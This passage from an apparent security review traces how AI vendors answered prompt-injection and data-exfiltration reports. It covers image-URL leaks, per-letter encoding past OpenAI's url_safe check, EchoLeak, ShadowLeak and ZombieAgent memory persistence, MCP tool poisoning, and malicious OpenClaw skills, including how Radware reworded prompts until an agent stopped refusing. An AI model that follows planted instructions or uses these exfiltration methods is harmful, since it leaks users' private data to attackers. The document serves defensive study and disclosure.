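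The available evidence suggests that OpenAI ended plugins because of weak demand. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in an interview that plugins "don't have product market fit", and OpenAI later asked the publisher to take the article down. Techopedia's *The End of ChatGPT Plugins* quotes OpenAI's own explanation, which was that GPTs could do everything plugins did and had improvements that users had asked for. At the end, the plugin store held just over 1,000 plugins, while the GPT store already had hundreds of thousands of GPTs.

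Neither Altman's remark nor OpenAI's explanation mentions security. OpenAI had known about the injection problem for a year and may have taken it into account, but no public evidence shows that it did. The plugins therefore don't count as a feature withdrawn because of a warning.

### Confirmation in GPT Actions

GPTs connected to outside services through Actions, which worked much like plugins. The main security improvement was that ChatGPT itself now asked the user to confirm operations. If a builder marked an operation as "consequential", ChatGPT had to ask every time. OpenAI's *Production notes on GPT Actions* gives booking and paying for a hotel room as an example. For other operations, ChatGPT showed an "always allow" button that let the user skip future confirmations. If the builder didn't mark an operation either way, ChatGPT treated it as consequential unless it was a GET request.

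LornaJane's *Add OpenAI flags to OpenAPI descriptions* shows that this setting already existed when Actions were new. It provided the kind of ChatGPT-level protection that Rehberger had asked for, and it did not rely on the model to report accurately what the user had said. Carmel credited GPTs with solving most of the problems that Salt Labs had found in plugins, partly because ChatGPT now warned users when it was about to send data to another company, but he added that they did not solve everything.

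The default for GET requests could still let an attack proceed without a warning. In Rehberger's demonstration, ChatGPT read an email and opened a web address, and neither step has to modify any data. A user who had clicked "always allow" for two such operations would get no further warning if an attacker combined them.

Builders could also mark a consequential operation as harmless. In *How to Disable Confirmation Requirement for External Service Calls in Custom GPT*, developers on OpenAI's forum recommended this to get rid of the confirmation prompts, which are tiresome when frequent, and one called it "a game changer". Microsoft uses the same setting in its 365 Copilot assistant and tells developers to keep confirmation on for anything with side effects, but it also leaves the decision to them.

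OpenAI is now replacing GPTs as well. It plans to retire most of them on 11 December 2026 and move their creators to a new product, again called plugins. OpenAI's *Configuring actions in GPTs* warns that custom Actions will not transfer automatically, so creators must set up and test a replacement. The new store has stricter entry requirements than the old one. OpenAI tells developers that a plugin may request only the permissions it needs. Developers must also justify labelling a tool as read-only or destructive, and the tools must pass a scan before OpenAI accepts a submission. These checks address several of the weaknesses that Iqbal and colleagues found in 2023. They offer less protection against Rehberger's attack, because the web page or email that hijacks a plugin may not exist yet when OpenAI reviews the plugin.

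## Data leaks through images and links, 2023 to 2026

Rehberger's Zapier demonstration needed two plugins, but ChatGPT could leak a conversation without plugins. In spring 2023, he and another researcher independently noticed that the chat window loaded any image the model included in an answer, and that the image's web address could carry private data to whoever ran the server. Over the next year, Rehberger reported almost the same flaw to Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These reports are the closest thing we have to a controlled experiment on how vendors respond to warnings, because the same person reported nearly the same flaw to each of them.

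### How an image leaks a conversation

Chat models format their answers in Markdown, a notation that uses punctuation marks to indicate headings, links and images. To include an image, the model writes a short description and a web address. The chat window then fetches the image from that address without the user clicking anything, as a browser does on any web page.

The server that receives the request usually logs the whole address, so the leak takes four steps:

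1. The model reads a web page, file or email that contains planted instructions.
2. It follows them and writes an image address on the attacker's server, with a summary of the conversation added to the end.
3. The chat window requests the image, which sends the full address to the server.
4. The attacker reads the summary in the server's log.

If the image is a single pixel, the victim may notice nothing.

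In *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version*, the software engineer Roman Samoilenko combined this leak with a trick for getting instructions into ChatGPT. Willison (2023), in a post of the same title, explained that a malicious website added the instructions to any text a visitor copied from it, so the visitor would unknowingly paste them into the chat. Samoilenko had found the leak at the end of March, a few days before Rehberger came across it.

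In Rehberger's version for Bing Chat, a comment or an advertisement on a web page could hijack the chatbot when a user discussed the page with it, without the user pasting anything. In his demonstration, the leak began only after two more turns of conversation and included a secret from elsewhere on the page.

### The same report to four companies

The dates in this table come from Rehberger's posts on Embrace The Red. Microsoft owns GitHub, so the eight products belong to four companies.

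| Product | Reported | First response | Fix confirmed | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat (Microsoft) | 8 April 2023 | Acknowledged the problem | 15 June 2023 | Images load only from a few Bing addresses |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 9 April 2023 | "Won't fix" | December 2023, in part | The web version checks each image address first |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 12 July 2023 | Validated on 18 July | 26 July 2023 | The user must click to show an image |
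| Azure AI Playground (Microsoft) | 24 July 2023 | Developing a fix by 1 September | 13 September 2023 | An added space stops image notation from working |
| Vertex AI's Generative AI Studio (Google) | 30 August 2023 | Accepted after 22 minutes | 19 October 2023, probably fixed earlier | Links and images appear as plain text |
| Bard (Google) | 19 September 2023 | No date given | 19 October 2023 | Apparently a filter on data in image addresses |
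| NotebookLM (Google) | 4 December 2023 | Confirmed the flaw | April 2024 | Images no longer leak data; method not given |
| GitHub Copilot Chat (Microsoft) | 25 February 2024 | Confirmed on 6 March | 12 June 2024 | Images no longer appear |

Microsoft fixed Bing Chat with a content security policy, a list of approved sites that a web page gives to the browser. The browser blocks images from anywhere else, whatever the model writes. Microsoft told Rehberger about the fix in June, although he later dated it to May. Anthropic's fix took two weeks, according to Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Claude Data Exfiltration Vulnerability Fixed*. Rehberger considered it imperfect but thought it stopped the automatic leak.

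These vendors could change the software that displayed the answers, so they did not have to solve prompt injection. On the response scale, most of the fixes count as patches for the reported route because they dealt only with images. Google's change to Vertex AI was a general control because it also removed clickable links. Amazon went just as far with its Q for Business assistant, which Willison reported could no longer produce links.

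Vendors did not fix flaws faster when the danger to users was greater. The Azure and Vertex tools could not yet fetch outside content, so an attacker had to get the user to paste something in or train a model on bad data. Rehberger rated both flaws medium severity in Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Fixes Data Exfiltration Vulnerability in Azure AI Playground* and *Google Cloud Vertex AI*, and both vendors fixed them within two months. ChatGPT could browse the web and read email through plugins, but its users waited more than eight months for a partial fix.

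Responses also varied within a single company. Google accepted the Vertex report in 22 minutes but was slow to fix a leak in NotebookLM, an experimental tool for analysing documents. Embrace The Red's *Bobby Tables but with LLM Apps* showed that a customer could put instructions in their own entry in a company's customer list, and that NotebookLM would leak another customer's details when an employee examined that entry. The instructions could also extract figures from a separate document. Rehberger published the post after 132 days without a fix, and Google deployed one within days.

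Anthropic and Microsoft had working mitigations by the end of July, which makes OpenAI's delay harder to excuse on technical grounds. That summer, Rehberger argued in Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* that a fix would have been simple and taken little effort in April, and he expected it to get harder as more plugins came to rely on ChatGPT loading their images. However, he was judging OpenAI's engineering from outside, and OpenAI had a reason to keep images for its plugins that did not apply to a developer's test page. Vendors who received reports later could also copy Microsoft's solution. Rehberger's posts describe demonstrations and no thefts, so they cannot establish whether any users lost data because of the slower fixes.

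Bard could leak data through images even though Google restricted them to an approved list of sources. When Rehberger tested it, Google's content security policy allowed images from any google.com address. But Google also lets customers run small programs on its own addresses through Apps Script. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Google Bard* describes how he wrote one that saved everything it received to a document he could read. An attacker could share a Google document containing instructions for Bard with a victim, who did not have to accept it. Google appears to have left the list unchanged and begun filtering data out of image addresses.

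GitHub Copilot Chat, an assistant for programmers, leaked data from a conversation when it analysed source code containing a malicious comment. Rehberger reported in Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot Chat* that it no longer displayed images after the fix. Willison, in a post of the same name, described the fix as a ban on images from untrusted sites, which would still have allowed images from trusted ones.

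### OpenAI's url_safe check

OpenAI had no bug bounty when Rehberger first wrote to it, so the two corresponded by email. Embrace The Red's *Data Exfiltration Vulnerabilities in LLM apps (Bing Chat, ChatGPT, Claude)* records OpenAI's decision not to fix the leak. Rehberger kept publishing demonstrations as ChatGPT gained features. In a live demonstration in December 2023, he used the flaw to take a consenting volunteer's conversation. The next day, he found that OpenAI had started to block the leak.

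The new check was called url_safe. Before displaying an image, the ChatGPT website sent the image's address to an OpenAI server, which classified it as safe or unsafe. The website did not request images with unsafe addresses. Running the check centrally gave OpenAI a record of suspicious addresses, but outsiders could not inspect its rules as they could those of a content security policy. The check also worked only in apps that OpenAI had built it into. The iPhone app lacked it at first, and Rehberger later found it missing from the Mac app too.

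The check was easy to bypass for small amounts of data. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, Rehberger set up one image for each of the 26 letters and 10 digits. The check let nine of the 36 through for no obvious reason, and he leaked the word "hi" with one request per letter. Willison (2023), in a post of the same name, called the solution "half-baked" and expected creative attackers to find other ways to hide data in an address.

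Splitting the data works because the check examines one address at a time. An address that ends in "h" reveals nothing private on its own, and the secret appears only when the addresses are put together in order. The technique is less reliable, though, because every extra request is another chance for the model to stop or make a mistake. *Silent Egress* (2026) measured this with an agent that automatically previewed web addresses. Planted text made the agent contact the attacker's server about 89 per cent of the time. Splitting the secret across several requests cut the leak rate by 73 per cent, but could evade a defence that examined each request separately.

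Rehberger soon found ways to leak more than a few letters. In October 2024 he reported that url_safe trusted windows.net, where Microsoft lets customers store files and read the logs of requests for them. An attacker could open an account there and collect whole sentences. He had found a similar problem with apache.org. The risk had also grown because ChatGPT now put details of past conversations into the model's input, so an attack in one chat could steal information from others. Some of these routes still worked when he published *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* on Embrace The Red in 2025. He had asked OpenAI for updates several times in the preceding month and received none. OpenAI strengthened the check around August 2025, more than two years after his first report.

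### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft had added several defences against data leaks to Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant for Word, Outlook, Teams and other office software. In January 2025 researchers at the start-up Aim Security found that a single email could get past all of them. They named the attack EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711).

When an employee asks Copilot a question, it searches their email, files and chats for relevant passages and adds these to the model's input. The malicious email therefore had to turn up in the search. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes a long email that repeated the same instructions under headings on common office subjects, such as training new staff and taking leave, so that many different questions could retrieve part of it. The instructions told the model to find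 the most sensitive information in its input and put it in an image address.

The attack passed four defences:

1. A classifier scanned text for prompt injections before it reached the model. Aim worded the instructions as if they were meant for the employee and never mentioned an AI.
2. Copilot removed outside links and images from its answers. Its filter caught the usual notation, which puts the address beside the link text, but missed another valid form that puts the address further down.
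3. A content security policy limited where the browser could load images from. The list included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address given to it, so Aim sent the request through Teams.
4. Copilot normally shows which documents it used. The email asked its reader never to refer to it, supposedly for compliance reasons, and Copilot left it out.

Aim had first tried a similar route through SharePoint, Microsoft's service for internal websites, but it required the victim to accept an invitation. With Teams, the victim only had to use Copilot normally. The attack could expose anything in the model's input, including files and earlier messages in the chat.

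Aim reported EchoLeak in January. Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss told Fortune that Microsoft called the finding groundbreaking, tried to fix it in April and discovered related problems in May (Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*). Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, date the full fix to May, while Gruss said the whole process took five months, which he considered very slow. He said part of the delay came from finding the right teams at Microsoft and explaining the problem to them. That is a little surprising, because Microsoft had closed the image leak in Bing Chat two years earlier.

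Aim waited for the fix before publishing on 11 June. Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists the flaw as critical, with a score of 9.3 out of 10, in *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). Microsoft applied the fix on its own servers, so customers did not have to install anything. It said that no customers had been affected, and Aim knew of no victims either. Microsoft did not explain in its statement to Fortune how it had checked, but any stolen data would have passed through its Teams service, so the company may have had useful logs.

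Aim called EchoLeak the first attack of its kind to need no click. The earlier image leak in Bing Chat had also needed no click, but the victim had to open a malicious page and could lose only what the chatbot had access to there. EchoLeak let an outsider access a company's private files. Aim also sold protection against such attacks, which gave it a reason to stress their novelty.

Microsoft's main changes count as patches for the reported route on the response scale. Reddy and Gujral say that Microsoft began stripping the overlooked notation from incoming messages. It also reportedly added options to keep outside email away from Copilot in some situations. Those options would count as a general control for customers who used them.

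### Approved sites that pass data on

EchoLeak used the same weakness as the Bard attack, a service on an approved site that would accept data from anyone. Willison's *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”* collects several more examples:

- Salesforce's list still included a site whose registration had expired. Researchers at Noma Security registered it themselves and received sales contacts from Salesforce's assistant, in a case published in September 2025.
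- The email program Superhuman allowed images from Google Docs, whose address also serves Google Forms. An attacker could have its assistant submit the contents of dozens of emails to a form.
- Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that works with a user's files, could connect to Anthropic's own servers. The security company PromptArmor had it upload the files to an attacker's Anthropic account.

Approving a site means approving every service its owner runs there, including any the owner adds later. The company that wrote the list of approved sites may not know about these additions.

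Leaks also returned in products that had already been fixed. In June 2025 a researcher reported CamoLeak, an attack that used ready-made image addresses, one for each letter, to steal data from private projects through GitHub Copilot Chat. OODA Loop's *GitHub Copilot Chat Flaw Leaked Data From Private Repositories* explains that these addresses got past the service GitHub used to screen images. GitHub responded in August by disabling images in Copilot Chat, according to Nudge Security, much as it had the year before. Microsoft 365 Copilot had another image leak in 2026, SearchLeak, which depended on how the chat window behaved while an answer was still appearing (trackr.live's *The Model Writes the URL That Leaks Your Data*).

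Programs outside the chat window can also make the request that leaks the data. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork agent could email its user without approval, and opening the email loaded any images in it. PromptArmor found that an agent replying in a messaging app such as Telegram can leak data through an ordinary link without anyone clicking it, because the app fetches a preview of each link it receives.

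### ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent

OpenAI's url_safe check controlled what the ChatGPT app displayed on a user's device. It did not cover Deep Research, an agent that OpenAI launched in February 2025 to browse the web for up to half an hour and write a report. Deep Research opened pages from OpenAI's servers. Users could connect it to their Gmail accounts, which gave it all three elements of Willison's lethal trifecta.

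In an attack it named ShadowLeak, the security company Radware used an email to make OpenAI's Deep Research agent leak personal data. The email appeared to be about a company restructuring but contained hidden instructions. When the user asked Deep Research to study the day's emails, the agent followed the instructions, found an employee's name and address in another message, and opened a web address that contained them. Nothing appeared on the user's screen, and an employer's security software could not see the request because it came from OpenAI's servers. Radware found no limit on which sites the agent could contact.

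Radware's *ShadowLeak* also describes the attempts that failed. The agent refused a plain request to send the data, and refused again when the researchers presented the request as the user's own. It became more cooperative when they named its browsing tool and told it to retry after errors, but it still sometimes left out the personal details. The researchers finally succeeded by asking it to encode the details first, supposedly to keep them secure. The agent's training had made the attack harder to write, but this final version worked every time in repeated tests.

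Radware reported ShadowLeak on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling Radware and acknowledged it on 3 September. After the fix, ChatGPT could open a web address only as received, without adding anything to the end. This restriction applied whether or not ChatGPT recognised an email as malicious, but Radware bypassed it within weeks.

The new attack, ZombieAgent, gave ChatGPT a complete address for every letter and digit. The model spelled out the stolen text by opening these addresses one after another, without having to alter any of them. This was Rehberger's 2023 technique with one improvement. Requests can arrive out of order, so Radware made a separate set of addresses for each position in the text. Ten characters need 360 addresses, which all fit in a single email.

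Radware's *ZombieAgent* went beyond a single theft by planting instructions in ChatGPT's long-term memory. OpenAI had tried to keep that memory apart from connected accounts by preventing a chat that had used an account from then using memory, but it had not blocked the opposite order. A malicious file could therefore save an instruction in memory to read a certain email before answering each message, and the attacker could put further orders in that email. The attack persisted into new chats, as Greshake and colleagues had forecast in 2023. Radware also had ChatGPT send it addresses from the victim's inbox, and Radware's server then emailed the same attack to those addresses. This was only a partial version of the self-spreading attack that Greshake and colleagues had predicted, because ChatGPT did not forward the message itself.

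OpenAI received the ZombieAgent report on 26 September and fixed the flaw on 16 December. During that period, the security company Tenable disclosed seven other ChatGPT weaknesses, some of which could expose memories and chat histories. The Hacker News (2025) reported that OpenAI had fixed only some of the seven.

### OpenAI's rule for public addresses

In January 2026, OpenAI explained how it decides which addresses are safe, in a paper and in *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link*. It had considered and rejected a list of trusted sites, partly because many reputable sites redirect visitors elsewhere and partly to avoid wearing users down with warnings.

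OpenAI instead checks the exact address against an index of public web pages, compiled by software that has no access to users' conversations. ChatGPT can automatically open an address that is already in the index. Otherwise, it looks for another source or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation. As Rehberger understands it, an address typed by the user also counts as safe for the rest of that chat. OpenAI says the same mechanism covers Deep Research and its Atlas browser, so it no longer applies only to images in the chat window.

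Under the rule, an attacker can steal a secret such as a password in one request only if a page with that password in its address is already in the index, and the attacker does not know the password in advance. But an attacker can publish a page for every letter, wait for OpenAI to index them all, and then leak the password one letter at a time. Rehberger pointed this out in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, and OpenAI acknowledges it in its paper. A large website probably has enough indexed pages already, since the planted text can assign a letter to any page.

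Using more pages lets an attacker leak the same data in fewer requests. A six-digit login code takes six requests with ten pages, one for each digit, but only two with a thousand pages, each standing for three digits. Rehberger suggested that OpenAI stop an agent from opening the same address twice in a session, which would interfere with leaks that use a small set of pages. It would do less against a large set, or against separate pages for each position as in ZombieAgent, although the attacker would have to get all of those pages indexed.

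Rehberger called the new rule a significant improvement that made attacks more complex without solving the problem. He worried that some OpenAI developers might not know about the check and would release features without it, as had happened with the mobile apps. He also noted that the check does not stop the model from following planted instructions. In May 2026 Permiso Security reported that ChatGPT still loaded images and showed working links from pages it had summarised, which could help an attacker trick the user (The Hacker News (2026)). OpenAI had never said that its check would prevent such deception.

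Anthropic had adopted a similar rule for Claude, which could open only addresses from the user, search results or pages it had already fetched. In July 2026 Willison described how Ayush Paul got around the rule with a website whose pages linked to one another letter by letter. Claude revealed its user's name, home city and employer through its choice of which links to follow. Anthropic stopped Claude from following links on fetched pages and said it had already found the problem internally.

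*The Framing Gap*, published in August 2026, found no leaks in 48 valid trials on ChatGPT, which is some evidence that its defences now work. The model leaked up to 100 per cent of the time when the researchers used it through OpenAI's programming interface, but they could not tell which part of ChatGPT made the difference. Zero leaks in 48 trials is also compatible with a true rate of about 6 per cent, and the test cannot rule out leaks through undiscovered routes. Check Point Research found a new route in 2026 in the environment where ChatGPT runs code, which OpenAI had described three years earlier as having no internet access.

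## The Model Context Protocol and OpenClaw

OpenAI reviewed ChatGPT's plugins before listing them, and it controlled the chat window that leaked data through images. Later tools often had no company in that role. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets anyone write tools for other people's AI applications, and OpenClaw is a free personal agent that people run on their own computers and extend with add-ons from strangers. Researchers warned about both, but it was often unclear who should respond.

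### How MCP connects tools to models

Anthropic published MCP in November 2024 as an open standard. The maker of a service, such as a calendar or a database, writes one connecting program, called a server, and any compatible AI application can then use it. The application's side of the connection is called the client. A server can run on a remote computer or on the user's own.

When a client connects to a server, it requests a list of the server's tools. For each tool, the server returns a name, a description in ordinary language and the required inputs. The client passes this text to the model, which chooses when to call a tool. Users can connect servers from several makers at once, and the model then receives all their descriptions together. ChatGPT plugins had worked in much the same way, but nobody has to approve an MCP server before people install it.

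By July 2026, MCP's software kits had more than 400 million downloads a month, four times as many as at the start of the year, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). Automated systems make many of these downloads, so the figure is a poor guide to the number of users, but OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon now help develop the standard.

### What the first specification required

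The protocol's designers knew that it was risky. The opening page of the first specification, Model Context Protocol (2024), compares tools to arbitrary code execution and states that "Hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool." Hosts are the AI applications, and this rule did not formally bind them, because the same page adopts a convention from internet standards under which only a capitalised "MUST" is binding. The strongest capitalised word in the security guidance was "SHOULD", which marks a recommendation. The designers also acknowledged that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level".

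The page on tools, also from Model Context Protocol (2024), divided the duties more precisely. Servers MUST check their inputs, control access, limit how often clients call them and clean up their outputs. Clients SHOULD ask users to confirm sensitive operations and show them a tool's inputs before sending anything. A person SHOULD always be able to refuse a tool call.

The specification placed its binding requirements on servers. These requirements help when an honest author is careless, but an attacker who writes a server can ignore them. Only the client could protect a user from a malicious server, and the specification made the client's protections optional.

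### Malicious tool descriptions

On 1 April 2025, the Zurich company Invariant Labs showed that a malicious server could steal a user's private files through instructions planted in a tool's description. Its *MCP Security Notification* (2025) called this attack tool poisoning. The researchers wrote a tool that added two numbers. In its description, they also instructed the model to read two private files and pass their contents to the tool as a "sidenote", while distracting the user with an explanation of arithmetic. One file held credentials for other services, and the other held a key for logging in to remote computers. When the researchers connected the tool to Cursor, a popular code editor with a built-in agent, the agent sent both files to the server.

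Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but its dialog hid most of the input, so a user could approve what looked like a simple sum without seeing the stolen key. Since November, the specification had recommended showing users the inputs to prevent exfiltration.

Invariant described two further problems:

- **Changed descriptions.** A server can show a harmless description when the user approves it and substitute a malicious one later. Invariant called this a "rug pull".
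- **Interference between servers.** The researchers connected a second, trusted server that sent email. The description of the adding tool told the model to send all email to the attacker's address. The agent obeyed even when the user named a different recipient, and it never had to call the adding tool. The AMZPRO plugin had interfered with ChatGPT in a similar but harmless way in 2023.

Invariant tested only Cursor in these experiments and reported no success rate. The victim also has to install the attacker's server, which takes more persuasion than getting someone to open a web page. If that server runs on the victim's computer, it may be able to steal files without involving the model. Tool poisoning is more worrying when the server is remote, or when it causes the model to use another server's tools to harm the user.

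Invariant recommended that clients show users the full descriptions, refuse any description that had changed since approval, and control the flow of data between servers. It sold software for the third. The first two are ordinary programming tasks, so client makers could do them without waiting for better models.

### A public issue opens private repositories

On 26 May, Invariant showed that an attack could succeed even if every server was honest. GitHub offers an official MCP server that lets an agent read and change a user's repositories, which is GitHub's name for projects. Anyone can post an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes how the researchers put planted instructions in one:

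1. The user asked Claude, running in Anthropic's desktop application, to look at the open issues in a public repository containing a Pac-Man game.
2. Claude read the planted issue and followed it to the user's private repositories.
3. It copied what it found into a pull request, a proposed change to the public repository that anyone could read.

The private information in the demonstration account included the names of other projects, a plan to move to South America and a salary. The model was Claude 4 Opus, which Anthropic had just released. Willison wrote in *GitHub MCP Exploited* that GitHub's server supplied the whole lethal trifecta by itself.

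Claude's desktop application asked for confirmation of each tool call by default. Invariant wrote that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop checking, though it did not measure how many. *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP*, published by DevClass, reported that careful users could avoid the attack by reading each request, but that there was "no obvious fix". Invariant said GitHub could not solve the problem by patching its server. It suggested that the agent's software allow access to only one repository per session.

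In August 2025, GitHub nevertheless began scanning what agents sent to public repositories through its remote server and blocking any passwords or access keys it recognised. In its announcement, GitHub (2025) warned that this would not stop other kinds of private data from leaking, so it would not have blocked the salary and the moving plans.

In December GitHub added two more protections (GitHub, 2025). The server now removes invisible text from issues and pull requests by default, but this doesn't stop an attacker who writes the instructions in visible text. Lockdown mode, which users must turn on, hides issues and comments on public repositories unless the people who wrote them have permission to change the code. It would have kept the agent from reading a stranger's issue, but it also hides genuine bug reports from strangers, which are much of the reason for having an agent read issues.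 On the response scale, the August change was a patch for part of the reported route, and Lockdown mode was a general control for those who enabled it.

On 6 July 2026, Noma Security showed that another GitHub product, Agentic Workflows, had the same problem. A public issue could make the product, then in preview, reveal the contents of private repositories. According to MCP.Directory's *GitLost*, an MCP server again leaked the data.

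### What later revisions changed

MCP's maintainers have revised the specification four times. Most of the changes have little to do with security, but each revision included some work on authorisation, the rules for how a client proves that a user has given it access to an account. The March 2025 revision introduced a framework based on OAuth (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The June revision required clients to state which server an access token was for, so that a malicious server could not obtain tokens meant for another (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The November revision let applications ask for permissions in stages instead of all at once (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The latest revision forbids clients from using credentials issued by one authorisation service with another (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). IntuitionLabs notes that supporting authorisation is still optional.

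These changes addressed real dangers for which engineers already had good solutions, as they had for the account takeovers that Salt Labs found in ChatGPT plugins. But authorisation would not have stopped the GitHub attack, because the agent had valid permission to read the private repositories and used it on a stranger's behalf. MCP's *Security Best Practices* describes a confused deputy attack in which a malicious client tricks an intermediary server into granting access, but in Invariant's demonstration the confused deputy was the model.

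The advice on user confirmation has barely changed. In July 2026, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) still said that there SHOULD be a human in the loop, in the same words as in 2024. A server may still change its list of tools over time. None of the four changelogs adds a requirement to show users the full descriptions or to ask them again when a description changes.

The closest thing to a control on tools is a set of labels, called annotations, that a server can use to mark a tool as read-only or destructive. The maintainers added them in the March 2025 revision, six days before Invariant's warning, so they were not a response to it. During the review, MCP's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers wondered how a client could use a label it could not trust. The compromise was to treat every label as a hint, which clients MUST regard as untrusted unless they trust the server.

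The maintainers acknowledged the limits of this approach in a blog post (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A dishonest server can label a tool read-only and then delete the user's files. Each label also describes only one tool, but the danger often comes from a combination, such as a tool that reads a calendar and another that runs code. The maintainers recommended firm technical limits for anything that had to be guaranteed. They also wrote that most clients still treated installing a server as enough reason to trust it, and that none showed the labels when asking users for approval.

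Five proposals for new labels were open at the time, including one from GitHub and OpenAI to mark sensitive data and untrusted content. A client could use such labels to detect when a session had all three parts of the lethal trifecta. The maintainers said that companies using MCP wanted more labels, while developers of autonomous agents found confirmations a nuisance and preferred to restrict the agent's environment.

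### OpenClaw's exposed control panels

The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger first released OpenClaw as Clawdbot, a pun on Claude. He renamed it Moltbot on 27 January 2026, after Anthropic raised trademark concerns, and then OpenClaw by the end of that week. The agent runs continuously on its owner's computer or a rented server. Owners give it access to their email, calendars, messaging apps and smart-home devices, and it can run commands on the machine. In ordinary use, it therefore combines all three elements of the lethal trifecta.

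Owners manage the agent through a control panel in a web browser. By default, they can open the panel only from the computer running OpenClaw, and the documentation recommends an encrypted connection for access from elsewhere. Many owners put the panel on the public internet instead. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* counted 21,639 exposed installations on 31 January, up from about 1,000 less than a week earlier. Most of these panels still required a token, which works like a password, so exposure did not necessarily mean that a stranger could take over the agent.

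Some had no such protection. MITRE (2026), an American non-profit that catalogues attack techniques, reported that a researcher had found hundreds of exposed panels on 25 January. The researcher could read the credentials stored for connected services, and gained full control of the sealed environment in which an agent ran by giving orders through the chat.

Other companies soon published larger numbers. Cruz's *OpenClaw (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* reports more than 30,000 exposed installations counted between 27 January and 8 February. The security-rating firm SecurityScorecard found 40,214 and judged 63 per cent of the deployments it observed to be vulnerable, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. SiliconANGLE's *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits* (2026) dates SecurityScorecard's report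 to 9 February. Penligent's comparison includes later press figures of 135,000 and 220,000, but these came from a constantly updated count and are not directly comparable with the others.

Exposure then fell. CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) reports that Censys counted 63,070 live installations on 31 March and attributes part of the decline to the repeated warnings. The warnings may well have helped, but some people probably just lost interest in a fashionable new program. The March count was also nearly three times what Censys had found in January, although Censys may have identified installations differently in the two counts.

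Attackers could reach OpenClaw even when its owner kept the panel private. MITRE described a flaw, CVE-2026-25253, that let an attacker take over a computer running OpenClaw if its owner clicked one link. The malicious page used a forged request to reach the agent's local control service and change its settings. The attacker could then turn off user confirmation, leave the sealed environment and run commands directly on the computer.

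On 3 February, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer showed that an ordinary web page could also hijack the agent. The page imitated OpenClaw's internal control markers and got the model to run a script. The script added instructions to the agent's future system prompts, and the agent then followed commands from a remote server. MITRE classed this as a demonstration, so it had no real victim. But it fulfilled two of the predictions that Greshake and colleagues made in 2023, persistence and remote control, on a product that many people were using.

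OpenClaw's maintainers do not count a prompt injection as a vulnerability if it stays within the permissions the owner has given the agent. OpenClaw's security documentation assumes that each installation has one trusted operator, and advises people who do not trust one another to use separate installations. This limits who can give the agent orders directly, but an agent with a single owner still reads emails and web pages written by strangers.

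### Malicious skills on ClawHub

Owners can extend OpenClaw with skills, which are packages of written instructions that may also contain code. The project runs a skill marketplace called ClawHub. In January 2026, anyone with a GitHub account more than a week old could publish there, according to VPN Central's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills*. ClawHub did not have even a single reviewer like the one who checked ChatGPT's plugins in 2023.

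On 26 January, researchers demonstrated the danger with their own skill, which could run any code they chose on a user's computer. MITRE reports that they made the skill look trustworthy by exploiting weaknesses in the marketplace's programming interface, and that it reached more than 4,000 downloads within an hour.

Criminals had the same idea. The security company Koi audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub at the start of February and found 341 malicious ones, about 12 per cent. It attributed 335 of them to a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. The skills posed as cryptocurrency tools, YouTube downloaders and software updaters. They came with professional-looking instructions to first install another program, which was malware. On Apple computers, it stole passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and files.

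A few skills were subtler. Two offered a working search of prediction markets, but a command hidden in the middle of their code let an attacker control the computer. Another claimed to report the weather but sent the agent's stored credentials to an outside website.

By 16 February, Koi had found 824 malicious skills, but ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills, so the known malicious share had fallen to about 8 per cent. VPN Central instead reported 1,184 malicious packages linked to 12 accounts, one of which had published 677. Bitdefender judged about 17 per cent of the skills it analysed in the first few weeks to be malicious.

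Unlike most earlier attacks on tool-using models, these came from real criminals with working malware. However, Koi did not say how many people they robbed, and their main trick, a fake prerequisite, is much older than language models. Calling the whole campaign prompt injection is also somewhat misleading. Owners install a skill so that the agent will follow its instructions, so the attack does not require the model to mistake data for a command.

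### What OpenClaw's maintainers changed

OpenClaw first responded by letting users report suspicious skills, a feature that Secure Blink dates to 2 or 3 February. Later that month, OpenClaw announced that VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, would check every skill on ClawHub. The marketplace would approve skills that looked harmless, attach a warning to suspicious ones and block downloads of malicious ones. It would also rescan every skill daily in case a harmless one changed. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the maintainers called the scanning "not a silver bullet", because a well-hidden prompt injection might get through, and that they planned to publish a threat model and a security roadmap.

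Scanning falls between two grades of the response scale. It covers every skill, like a general control, but it works only if the scanner recognises the attack. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested this by studying ClawHub from February to May and found five malicious skills still available:

- Two posed as assistants for financial traders and used almost the same fake prerequisite as ClawHavoc, with a new server and different malware.
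- One hid its malware in a file padded with 22 megabytes of filler, too large for many scanners. The security company JFrog had publicly identified it in March, yet users could still download it in mid-May.
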